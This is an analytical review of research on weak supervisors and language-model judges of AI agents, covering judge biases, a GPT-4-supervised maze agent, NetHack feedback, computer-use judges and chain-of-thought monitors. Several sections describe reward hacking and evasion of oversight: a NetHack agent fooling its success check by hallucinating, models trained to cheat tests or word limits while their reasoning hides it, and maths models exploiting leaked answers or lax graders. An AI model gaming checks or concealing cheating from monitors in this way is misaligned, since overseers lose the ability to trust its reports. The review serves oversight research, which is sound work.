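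Better counting also won't stop a model that judges itself from accepting a wrong answer because of the same belief that produced it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five models choose between their own answer and another model's on questions about long stories and articles. Exactly one answer in each pair was correct. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer 73% of the time, although that answer was correct only 66% of the time. Larger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell the most on questions they had got wrong.

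The researchers tried to hide which answer was the judge's own. Replacing two words in that answer with synonyms reduced the bias. They then had the judge paraphrase the other answer, so that both were in its style, and the bias got worse. With the styles matched, the judge tended to choose the answer it agreed with. A supervisor that judges only other models' work can have the same problem, because some of their wrong answers will match the ones it would give.

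A model's bias toward its own answers may depend on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports no such bias when the task is to copy the answer out of a given text. The judge can find the answer in the text, so it has less need to rely on its own beliefs.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found only a weak correlation between skill at answering and skill at judging across 11 models and 21 tasks, mainly because verdicts varied with the particular responses being judged. They strengthened the correlation by having the judge answer first and use its own answer as a reference. This makes sense for a judge that is good at the task, but a supervisor that usually fails at it would be comparing good work with a wrong answer.

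### Giving the judge the right answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied how well models grade the correctness of answers to conversational questions. Judges did much worse on questions they could not answer themselves, a weakness that a good overall average could hide. They improved when given a correct answer written by a person. Qwen2.5-7B with high-quality references agreed with human graders more than GPT-4o did with references written by a model, so the quality of the reference can matter more than the strength of the judge.

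The limitation is that somebody has to produce the reference. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that checking only a sample of a judge's verdicts and correcting the rest statistically saves little when measuring a model's accuracy. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. A measurement that would take 1,000 labels without a judge still takes at least 500 with such a judge.

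A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. The judges only had to check whether an answer matched the reference, so an answer that matched the false one should have passed. But GPT-4o's accuracy in grading answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as one person's name in place of another's. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference because those answers contradicted what the models had learned in training.

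GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. But larger size alone didn't help, and some large models were more affected than smaller ones from the same family. Stronger instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its loss when the false reference was plausible, but on science questions with random references the loss grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

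The more relevant case for a weak supervisor is a mistaken judge given a correct reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tested judges on questions the judges had answered wrongly, using both the correct reference and one that matched the judge's mistake. Grading accuracy was nearly the same with either. This suggests that judges give up a mistaken answer fairly readily when given the right one, and that they override a reference mostly when they are very confident in their own answer, which on well-known facts is usually correct.

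## A language model supervising a maze agent

Nait El Barj and Sautory took a maze agent that had learned the wrong goal and tried to correct it by training it on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. In the same experiment, GPT-4 Turbo scored 10% for solving and 77% for judging. The experiment is an early and unusually direct test of whether a supervisor can help with a task it fails at.

### A mouse that runs to the corner

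The agent plays Maze, one of the Procgen games that OpenAI built to test how well agents play levels they have not seen. It controls a mouse and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 for anything else. The game generates a new maze each time, so the agent can't memorise a route.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When they put the cheese in random places in unfamiliar mazes, the mouse ignored it and still found its way to the upper right corner.

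This is goal misgeneralization. The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues requires a low reward in the new environment and evidence that the agent is still pursuing some goal. The evidence is that the agent's path is more probable for agents that each pursue some goal than for arbitrary policies that nobody has optimised. A mouse that keeps bumping into walls also earns little reward, but it has lost its skill rather than changed its goal.

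The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the cheese. But the training mazes contained no evidence about whether the cheese or the corner mattered. Langosco and colleagues call a stand-in goal like the corner a proxy. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

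Varying the position of the cheese within a region around the corner during training makes the mouse more likely to find cheese elsewhere. A larger region helps more, although the mouse still relies on location until the region is quite large. Many agents end up with a mixture of goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained with the cheese in the five-by-five block nearest the corner. In some new mazes the network ran to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese.

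### Thinking of a maze that reveals the fault

Nait El Barj and Sautory trained their agent with the ordinary reward for 50 million steps, then paused and showed 300 rollouts from the training mazes to GPT-4. Each rollout consisted of the maze, written as a grid of numbers (1 for a wall, 0 for an open square, 2 for the start and 10 for the cheese), and a list of the squares the mouse had visited. They told GPT-4 that training seemed to be working and asked for settings in which the mouse would fail to reach the cheese. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location.

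If the cheese is in the corner of the maze, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the corner take the same path, and even a perfect judge would find nothing wrong with it. Someone has to think of a maze in which the two mice would behave differently.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of insight than it looks. The prompt already suggested that the mouse might fail elsewhere. The sample answer that Nait El Barj and Sautory print lists eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes, new starting points and fake cheeses, but mentions no particular maze or path. GPT-4 might have written the same list without seeing any rollouts, and the researchers don't report testing this. They also knew from the earlier work which of the eight to pick. A developer without that knowledge would have had to try them all, though that may not take long in a simulator.

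Researchers can find revealing mazes without a language model. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for mazes with high regret, where the mouse earned much less than the best possible mouse would have, and to train the mouse on them. In their version of the corner maze, ordinary training produced a corner-seeking mouse unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the program chose the mazes, 1% was enough to prevent corner-seeking.

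Such a program has trouble if revealing mazes never appear, unless it can also edit mazes to move the cheese. A language model can suggest a change that has never occurred in training. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in the revealing mazes, because the program can't measure regret without one. Nait El Barj and Sautory assume that no such reward is available there, and GPT-4's preferences are meant to replace it.

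### Comparing 1,800 pairs

Following GPT-4's suggestion, the researchers generated mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and recorded 158 rollouts of the paused agent. The mouse reached the cheese within 50 steps in 46% of them. The researchers cut longer rollouts off at 50 steps and paired rollouts from mazes of the same size, which gave 1,800 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 chose the path it preferred, given that the mouse should get to the cheese and generalise that goal. The researchers prompted it to give its choice first and then justify it, so it could not reason in writing before answering.

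GPT-4 chose the second rollout 56% of the time and the first 43%, and gave no preference in 1% of cases. To correct for this position bias, the researchers averaged the answers from both orders, as Lee's team had done. A rollout got a full preference label if GPT-4 chose it both times, and the pair was labeled a tie if the choice changed with the order.

Swapping the order of the options removes the tilt, but it doesn't recover the judgement that GPT-4 failed to make. The tilt can also understate how often the order decides the answer. Suppose a judge always picks the first option on 20 pairs out of 100, always picks the second on 33, and judges the other 47 on their merits. It has the same 13-point tilt as GPT-4, but the order alone decides 53 of its answers.

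Position bias persists, but its size varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures it as the difference between the first option's share of wins and one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and on the same scale GPT-4's in the maze experiment would be 0.07. Reasoning models did better on average, but of the three expected to fall below 0.05, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compares judgements of summaries, the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice in 908 cases. It chose the second option in both orders in 794 of them and the first in both orders in one.

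Counting the answers that change gives larger numbers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the order made verdicts inconsistent 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% of the time for Llama 3 8B. Averaging the Llama model's verdicts over the two orders would produce mostly ties.

GPT-4's firm preferences in the maze experiment are harder to explain. If 46% of attempts succeed, about half of random pairs contain one success and one failure, and the rest contain two attempts with the same outcome. Matching mazes by size probably makes same-outcome pairs more common, because the mouse presumably fails more often in large mazes. But the reward model's published scores imply that at most about a third of the labels in its test were ties. So unless the test pairs were unusual, GPT-4 consistently preferred one of two attempts with the same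 outcome in at least one pair in six. Some of those preferences may have been sensible, for example if one mouse got closer to the cheese before time ran out, but others may have had nothing to do with the goal.

### A reward model that agrees with GPT-4

The reward model gives a number to each step the mouse takes, and a rollout's score in the Bradley-Terry formula is the sum of these numbers. Nait El Barj and Sautory trained the model on 1,412 pairs from 142 of the mazes. They tested it on the other 388 pairs, each with at least one rollout from the remaining 16 mazes.

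The reward model counted as having a clear preference only if it gave one rollout a probability above 87.5%, which means the two scores had to differ by more than about 1.95. Precision is the share of the reward model's classifications of a given kind that matched GPT-4's label. Recall is the share of GPT-4's labels of that kind that the reward model reproduced.

| GPT-4's label | Precision | Recall |
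|---|---|---|
| First rollout better | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Tie | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Second rollout better | 0.97 | 0.53 |

With a recall of 0.52, the reward model missed 48% of those pairs, but many of them must have landed in the middle, where it may have leaned the right way without reaching 87.5%. When it had a clear preference, GPT-4 nearly always shared it. The researchers describe the reward model as cautious but accurate, and think its caution helps filter noise out of GPT-4's labels.

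All of these figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not with the truth. A reward model that copied GPT-4 perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 1.00 on every one. The claim about noise is therefore untested, and a cautious reward model might just as well be discarding correct labels. This would have been easy to check, because the game records whether the mouse reached the cheese.

The test was also fairly easy. Sixteen mazes can form at most 120 pairs among themselves, so at least 268 of the 388 test pairs included a rollout that the reward model had seen in training.

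A reward model could also reach high agreement with GPT-4 through a shortcut. In Procgen's Maze, reaching the cheese ends the attempt, so successful rollouts are usually short and failed ones run to the 50-step limit. A reward model that subtracted the same amount for every step would therefore score successes above failures without using the cheese's position, and it would agree with GPT-4 whenever GPT-4 preferred the success. Nait El Barj and Sautory report no results that show whether their reward model had learned to use the cheese's position or only the rollout's length.

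### Training on GPT-4's preferences

The agent then went back to its original mazes for the remaining 25 million steps, with a new reward:

R′ = λ · (learned reward) + (1 − λ) · (original reward)

At λ = 1, the agent learns only from the reward model, and at λ = 0.5 both rewards have equal weight. A second agent trained on the original reward for all 75 million steps, for comparison. The researchers did this for cheese regions of different sizes and tested the agents in mazes with the cheese anywhere. The results at λ = 1 were:

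| Size of the cheese region in training | Reward in the test mazes, compared with the original reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | No improvement |
| 2 to 7 | Higher, with the largest gain at 4 |
| 8 | About the same |
| 9 | Higher |
| 10 | About the same |

Every agent trained this way still earned the maximum reward in its training mazes, so the new reward did not damage its skill there.

In a region of size 1, the cheese is always in the corner, and GPT-4 did not help the agent. The agent never trained in the new mazes, which the researchers used only to collect rollouts for labelling. In the original mazes, running to the corner always meant running to the cheese, so rewarding the agent for finding cheese also rewarded it for heading to the corner. With a larger region, the cheese is sometimes a few squares from the corner, so the reward model can penalise an agent that heads for the corner and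 misses the cheese. With a very large region, the ordinary reward already teaches the agent to look for cheese, which leaves less for the reward model to correct.

Nait El Barj and Sautory kept the agent in its old mazes to cover cases where developers can't change the training environment or have no reward for the changed one. If developers lack only the reward, the agent could practise in the new mazes and learn from GPT-4's preferences there, which might work even for a region of size 1. This version of the method seems more useful, since developers who can collect rollouts in a new environment can often train in it too.

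At λ = 0.5, the agent did no better than with the original reward when the region was smaller than 4. The researchers think the 10 points for reaching the cheese outweighed the reward model's penalties because the penalties were mild and rare.

### What GPT-4 had to check

Nait El Barj and Sautory use the gap between 77% and 10% to explain why a supervisor that can't solve mazes could help. They conclude that a supervisor only needs to assess an agent's behaviour against the intended goal, without being able to do the task.

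Judging a finished path requires few of the skills needed to solve the maze. A solver has to find a route around the walls, while a judge only has to check whether the last square on the mouse's list is the one marked 10. The judge can ignore the walls, since the game doesn't let the mouse walk through them. A short program would do this perfectly, so the surprising part of the result may be that GPT-4 got 23 of 100 verdicts wrong. It may have miscounted rows and columns in a block of digits, or guessed from the general shape of the path.

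A different question about the same maze can remove the advantage. To say that a maze has no route to the goal, a judge has to rule out every route. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested newer models on a set of mazes that included 28 without a route. Without reasoning first, GPT-5.4 answered that 25 of those 28 had one.

The 10% is also hard to interpret. The five mazes that GPT-4 solved all needed three moves or fewer, and Nait El Barj and Sautory don't report how many such mazes the sample contained. If there were only five, GPT-4 solved every easy maze and no others, and a sample with more easy mazes would have given it a better score. The format of the maze also affects performance, and Nait El Barj and Sautory used a grid. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of five-by-five mazes when the prompt listed which squares connect,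 but 34% when it showed the same kind of maze as a grid of characters.

Still, GPT-4 clearly failed at mazes of any length in that format, and its judging accuracy was well above the 50% expected from guessing. With only 100 verdicts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 85%. But those verdicts were about whether a single mouse reached the cheese. The training signal came from comparisons between two mice, and the researchers don't report how often those were right.

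### What else could explain the gain

The mouse did better with the learned reward than the comparison agent did with more training on the original one, but this doesn't show that GPT-4's judgement made the difference. Any new reward might have weakened the mouse's habit of running to the corner, and a plain penalty for each step might have pushed it towards the cheese, because only reaching the cheese ends the attempt.

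Two more reward models would have been useful controls and taken little extra work to train. One would be trained on the same pairs with the labels shuffled. If the mouse improved just as much with that model, GPT-4's preferences contributed nothing. The other would be trained on the true outcomes, to show how much GPT-4's mistakes hurt the mouse's performance.

Nait El Barj and Sautory also don't mention repeating any run with a different random start, which can change the result of this kind of training a lot. Langosco's team checked that their mice ran to the corner in several separate runs, and Abdel Sadek's team averaged over repeated runs. Testing ten region sizes only partly makes up for this. Suppose the learned reward made no difference. If the three draws were true ties, seven wins and no losses would happen by luck about once in 128 times. If the draws could have gone either way,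 seven or more wins out of ten would happen about 17% of the time. The runs may also have shared a reward model, in which case its quirks would affect all ten results.

### Newer supervisors

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The closest later work is Whittingham's *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, a four-week personal project with GPT-4o-mini as the supervisor. A robot in a simulated house gets a reward for finding a piece of fruit, and a cat is usually in the way. The robot learned to find the fruit in 99% of attempts, but the cat survived only 38% of them.

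Whittingham showed GPT-4o-mini 10,000 attempts as sequences of pictures and asked whether the robot's actions aligned with human values, without mentioning that the cat mattered. After the robot had two rounds of training with a reward model fitted to the answers, the cat survived in 97% of attempts and the robot still found the fruit in 94%.

Unlike in the maze experiment, the labels can be compared with what happened. GPT-4o-mini approved 3,748 of the 3,760 attempts in which the cat lived and 188 of the 6,240 in which it died. This is far better than GPT-4's 77%, though recognizing that a cat has died may be easier than identifying a mouse's final coordinates. The labels depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When an earlier prompt asked whether the actions "violate human values", GPT-4o-mini rejected nearly every attempt.

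The project supports the idea that a language model can notice bad behavior that the reward doesn't account for. It provides less evidence about weak supervisors, because Whittingham didn't test whether GPT-4o-mini could itself steer the robot to the fruit. The supervisor also didn't have to come up with a situation that would reveal the bad behavior, since Whittingham had already put the cat in the robot's way.

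A repeat of the maze experiment would now need harder mazes or a model with its reasoning switched off. In Rodríguez Salgado's test, GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes from pictures, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 from text. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 15. On ten larger mazes, each 20 by 20, GPT-5.5 got four right even with reasoning, and three of those four had no route. It could probably still tell whether a mouse in a maze that size had ended up on the cheese.

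## What a supervisor can see in a record of behaviour

GPT-4 could tell whether the mouse had reached the cheese because the record listed the squares the mouse had visited and the cheese's position. Without the cheese's position, even a perfect maze solver could only have guessed. How much a supervisor can catch depends on the record as well as its skill, and adding information to the record sometimes helps more than using a more skilled supervisor.

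Suppose a firm asks an agent to look up the melting points of ten substances in a database and enter them in a spreadsheet. The agent might look up seven and fill in the other three from memory. A supervisor can catch this without knowing any of the melting points, because the list of actions shows seven searches instead of ten.

Or the agent might look up all ten and type them in correctly, but the program might fail to save the file. Every action would be right, so a supervisor would have to see the outcome, an empty file, to know that something went wrong.

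The agent might also enter the melting point of white phosphorus, although the striking strip on a matchbox contains red phosphorus. It would still have made all ten searches and completed the spreadsheet, so only someone who knows the right answer could see the failure.

A supervisor that can't do the task is most likely to catch problems in the agent's conduct. It can also catch bad outcomes if the record includes them. To notice the wrong kind of phosphorus, it needs knowledge the agent lacked, unless the agent writes that it doesn't know which kind the firm uses and will guess.

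### Judging a dungeon game by its messages

A supervisor can sometimes provide a useful signal from a record that contains very little information. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon and fights monsters. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game prints a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The supervisor, an open language model called Llama 2 70B, saw only these messages, without a map or a list of the agent's moves.

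The messages came from roughly 10,000 games played by agents at various stages of training. The researchers drew 500,000 pairs of game screens and gave Llama 2 the messages from each pair. They prompted the model to describe its knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages, and choose the one that showed more progress. They also included a hint that killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs were good.

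Llama 2 could also answer that neither message was better. For example, it had no preference between an empty message and "It's solid stone", which appears when the player walks into a wall. Each such answer counted as a tie, which pulled the two messages' scores together. A supervisor that has to choose would settle such pairs by some irrelevant feature, such as position or length, and the reward model would learn from those choices. Klissarov and colleagues say that allowing ties reduces noise, though they don't report a run without them.

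Llama 2's understanding of the game was shaky. It chose a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet over the one about solid stone, which seems reasonable. But its stated reason was that the staircase led deeper into the dungeon, and a staircase up leads the other way. The mistake did no harm here because the preference label records only the choice.

The reward model learned from these labels to score single messages. Before using the scores, the researchers set the lower half to zero and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game. A message that scored 1 the first time therefore scored 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third.

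An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the score itself, averaged over ten runs of each. An agent trained on both rewards did better still.

This result reflects the weaknesses of the score as well as the strengths of Llama 2. Reaching a new level of the dungeon earns points, so the agent trained on the score hurried downwards and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences killed more monsters and lived longer. This agent's reward also came earlier, because Llama 2 favoured messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages, which tend to come before any event that earns points.

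The two agents also treated their pets differently. Every player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. The score-trained agent killed its pet 99.4% of the time, and the other agent 33.4% of the time. Most people would object to this, and a supervisor with information about attitudes to harming pets can point that out, although the score doesn't reflect it.

Klissarov and colleagues ran a control that the maze experiment lacked. They replaced Llama 2's preferences with a reward of 1 for every message, and the resulting agent was not competitive, so the gain didn't come merely from having some extra reward. But Llama 2's preferences weren't enough by themselves either, because the agent got stuck in endless loops without the division for repeated messages. The preferences also favoured picking up armour and weapons, as a good player would, but the agent couldn't pick them up in this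 version of the game. The messages contained no information about what the agent could and couldn't do.

The researchers also had a language model play NetHack directly, and it made no progress. They put little work into the prompts, so a better attempt might have got further. Still, the experiment is a reasonable example of a supervisor giving a useful signal for a game it probably couldn't play.

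### How much the supervisor has to know

Before choosing Llama 2, Klissarov and colleagues prompted it and an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, for information about NetHack. Llama 2 gave a long, accurate description of the game, while FLAN-T5 described it as a first-person shooter. A supervisor that mistook NetHack for a shooter might still prefer killing a monster to walking into a wall, but it would have no reason to value a staircase. The researchers didn't train an agent on FLAN-T5's preferences, so the comparison suggests that a supervisor needs some minimum knowledge of the task but doesn't show how much.

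Their other tests suggest that supervision improves gradually as the supervisor knows more. When the agent had to reach the third level of the dungeon, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was a better supervisor than the 13-billion version, which was better than the 7-billion one. Removing a single human-written sentence of hints about monsters, gold and stairs from the prompt lowered the agent's score, but the agent still played well. Llama 2 could apparently infer a NetHack player's goals without the hints.

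### An agent that hallucinated its goal

In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. It received a reward of 50 for finding her and nothing for getting close. The agent made no progress when trained on this reward alone, but succeeded about 30% of the time when the reward from Llama 2's preferences was added.

In its successful runs, the agent almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent then approached a monster and avoided attacking it until the monster looked like the oracle. The program that tested for success checked only the appearance of nearby characters, so it marked the task as complete.

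Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because each reward alone led to acceptable behaviour, but the two together did not. The agent learned to survive and fight from the reward based on Llama 2's preferences, and those skills let it exploit a flaw in the success check. The agent trained only on the task reward may have looked harmless because it lacked the skills to cheat.

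The behaviour also depended on the wording of the supervisor's prompt. With another prompt that meant much the same, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and find the real oracle. When the researchers changed the check so that a hallucinating agent couldn't pass, the agent trained with the original prompt still found her, though less often.

A supervisor wouldn't need to play NetHack well to catch this. The success check counted the game as a win, but a record of the agent's position would show that it had stayed on the first level, far from the oracle. Llama 2 couldn't have caught it, because it compared single messages collected before this agent existed and was never given a whole game.

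### Judging compared with acting

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to four kinds of task: NetHack, the word-guessing game Wordle, a set of difficult web tasks called MiniWob-Hard, and MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm does things like opening a drawer. The paper compared two ways to use a language model. In one, GPT-4o was given example solutions, criticised its own plans over several rounds, and chose every action itself. In the other, a language model compared observations from the task, and an agent trained on a reward model fitted to the language model's preferences.

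GPT-4o performed poorly in most of the four environments. It matched the trained agents only on MiniWob-Hard, where the actions are coarse and easy to put into words, such as clicking on a named element of a page.

The comparison doesn't measure the gap between judging and acting in one model, because different models did the judging and the acting. Llama 3 judged the text tasks, and PaliGemma, a small model that reads images, judged the robot tasks. Both were less capable than GPT-4o, which makes the result stronger evidence for weak supervisors. But Klissarov and colleagues didn't test how well either judge could act.

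The larger problem is that the trained agents learned by trial and error, while GPT-4o had to act without any training on the task. With enough practice, an agent might beat GPT-4o even if the feedback it learned from was mediocre. A comparison in which both agents practised is more useful. Agents trained on the models' preferences averaged 89.9 across the four kinds of task, against 86.3 for agents trained on rewards that people had designed. However, the first average includes a MetaWorld score that comes from a version of PaliGemma with extra training.

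The researchers also tested whether language models understood what actions do by having them predict the next observation. The models were right 65% of the time on MiniWob-Hard, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A model needs to make such predictions when it acts, but not when it judges a record that already shows the result of each action.

But the judge has to interpret the result correctly. When Klissarov and colleagues altered the colour code in Wordle, Llama 3's feedback became almost useless because the model read the colours by the usual rules. Adding a few hints about the new rules to the prompt fixed this.

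In one robot task, sweeping an object into a hole, agents trained on PaliGemma's feedback succeeded only 15% of the time because PaliGemma couldn't recognise what the pictures showed. The researchers trained it on captions that GPT-4o had written for such pictures. About 100 captions were enough to improve the agents considerably, and PaliGemma didn't need to learn how to move the arm.

### Unfinished work that passes

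More recent supervisors judge agents that click, type and run commands on ordinary computers. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, of which 43% succeeded. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. Under the labelling rules, an attempt failed if the agent hadn't obtained or checked its answer on the computer, even if the answer was correct, so the agent that filled in melting points from memory would have failed.

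The researchers then asked 27 models to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. Each judge saw the agent's written thoughts and actions at every step and, by default, the last five screenshots. The researchers also made a hard set of 284 attempts, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. The table lists four of the judges, with Youden's index calculated from their scores.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Index | Successes accepted (hard set) | Failures accepted (hard set) | Index (hard set) |
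|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 0.80 | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 18% | 0.78 | 81% | 50% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 0.66 | 91% | 83% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 54% | 0.46 | 99% | 98.5% | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27 judges, at 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard set. Since 70% of the attempts in the hard set were failures, a judge that rejected everything would have been about as accurate there, though its index would be zero. On the hard set, GPT-4o's verdicts carried almost no information about whether an attempt had succeeded, and Qwen3-VL-30B's carried none.

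Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for two thirds of all mistakes. Wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one overall and about two to one among the strongest judges. Part of this imbalance arose because there were more failures than successes, so a judge equally prone to both mistakes would have a ratio of about 1.3 to one. The rest is leniency, which in training would reward agents for stopping early.

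Sun and colleagues looked for the cause by changing what the judge could see. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the same judge was asked again with some randomness in its answers. The judges therefore seem to rely far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. They tend to believe a confident claim at the end of that account that the task is done.

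This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the closing claim. Removing the agent's thoughts but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so on balance the thoughts helped the judges. Changing only the last sentence would test the explanation more directly.

The pattern fits the difference between conduct and outcome. On the hard set, judges caught more of the failures caused by bad planning, which they could read about in the text, than of those caused by misreading the screen. An agent that misreads the screen also writes a misleading account of it, so the judge has to look at the screenshot to find the mistake.

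Judges can also have trouble assessing conduct. Sun's team had both people and models rate how well the actions in successful attempts matched the purpose of the task. People used only two rating levels for these attempts, so a judge that always gave the same rating would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%. The judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. It is much easier to notice that an agent skipped three searches than that it took a slightly inappropriate route to the right result.

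Longer reasoning improved the weaker judges by a few points but barely helped the strongest. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best of them, because the three tended to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly telling the judge to verify that the task is complete, but leave this for later work.

Training a judge worked better. The team trained a nine-billion-parameter model on nearly 100,000 judgements of other attempts, keeping only attempts on which strong judges had agreed. This model accepted 42% of the failures in the hard set, against 83% for GPT-4o. It also accepted fewer of the successes, 66% against 91%, but its index was 0.24, against 0.08 for GPT-4o. A small supervisor can evidently learn to reject more failures, at least when stronger ones provide the training judgements.

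The study didn't measure whether each judge could do the tasks itself, so it shows how capable models fail as supervisors but not how much of the failure comes from weakness at the tasks.

### Reading the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can reveal failures that a supervisor would otherwise miss. For example, a supervisor that can't program well may not notice that a program passes its tests by cheating. If the model wrote beforehand that it would make the tests pass without solving the problem, the supervisor can detect the cheating by reading that sentence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a weaker model to check a stronger model's reasoning for signs of cheating.

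The method depends on the model mentioning the cheat in its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with models they had trained to do something other than what the prompt asked. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model rated two responses that people had liked equally, and it got a higher reward for favouring the one by Google's Gemini over the one by Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the prompt asked for a program that passed all the tests, but the reward required the program to pass some and fail at least one. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on rewards that matched the prompts.

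A monitor received the prompt, the intended goal and the model's reasoning, and had to say whether the model was pursuing some other goal. It didn't see the final answer. This made the test strict, since anyone who saw the answer to the first task could just count the words.

The better of the two monitors, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged only 18% of the attempts that cheated. Some models wrote three times the permitted number of words after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. Others shortened their reasoning on the programming task to phrases like "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check.

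Yan and Hewitt summarise each monitor with two scores. Both multiply a measure of how much cheating the monitor catches by a measure of how often it leaves other attempts alone, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.13 and 0.17, and the weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, was lower by 0.09 and 0.12. Flagging by coin toss would score about 0.25 but would wrongly flag half the honest models, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna scored low mostly because it rarely flagged anything.

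The advantage of the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, came from tasks where the reasoning contained a clue. If a model listed many topics to cover, GPT-5.6 Luna could infer that the answer would be too long. If the reasoning included a draft of the program, GPT-5.6 Luna could look for bugs in it. On the rating task, it detected no more cheating than GPT-4.1 mini, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written which response.

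Yan and Hewitt then kept the same monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, but retrained the models to state in their reasoning what the reward favoured. The monitor flagged 85% of the cheating, up from 18%, though on the rating task it also wrongly flagged more of the honest models. No change of monitor in the study had nearly as large an effect as this retraining. Training can also have the opposite effect, changing a model's reasoning until it no longer shows the failure.

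### Measuring how early the answer comes

A monitor can sometimes detect cheating even when the reasoning reads normally. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that cheating usually takes less work than doing the task. A model that has found the answer somewhere doesn't need its reasoning to reach it, however long and careful that reasoning looks.

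A method called TRACE cuts a model's reasoning off at various points and forces the model to answer immediately. For a maths problem, it samples five answers at each point and records the share that earn the reward. It plots this share against the percentage of the reasoning written so far, and uses the area under the curve as the score. An honest model that can answer only after 90% of its reasoning would score about 0.1, while one that had the answer at the start would score about 1. TRACE flags an attempt if its score is above the same model's average before training.

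The researchers tested the method by training models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. Some maths problems had the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In others, the program that checked answers accepted any negative number.

One problem is to count the ways a student can arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions. The model was given the answer, 48, in the prompt and wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, and the model had apparently forced its reasoning to reach that answer of 48. A supervisor that can multiply would notice the error even if it couldn't solve the problem.

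With the other loophole, the model reasoned its way to 115,200 and put a minus sign in front. The reasoning shows no evidence of cheating, because the cheat is entirely in the final answer. Anyone who reads this answer can tell something is wrong, since a number of arrangements can't be negative. Even without the minus sign, 115,200 is impossible, because seven books can stand in only 5,040 orders. In many other problems, though, a negative answer would look ordinary.

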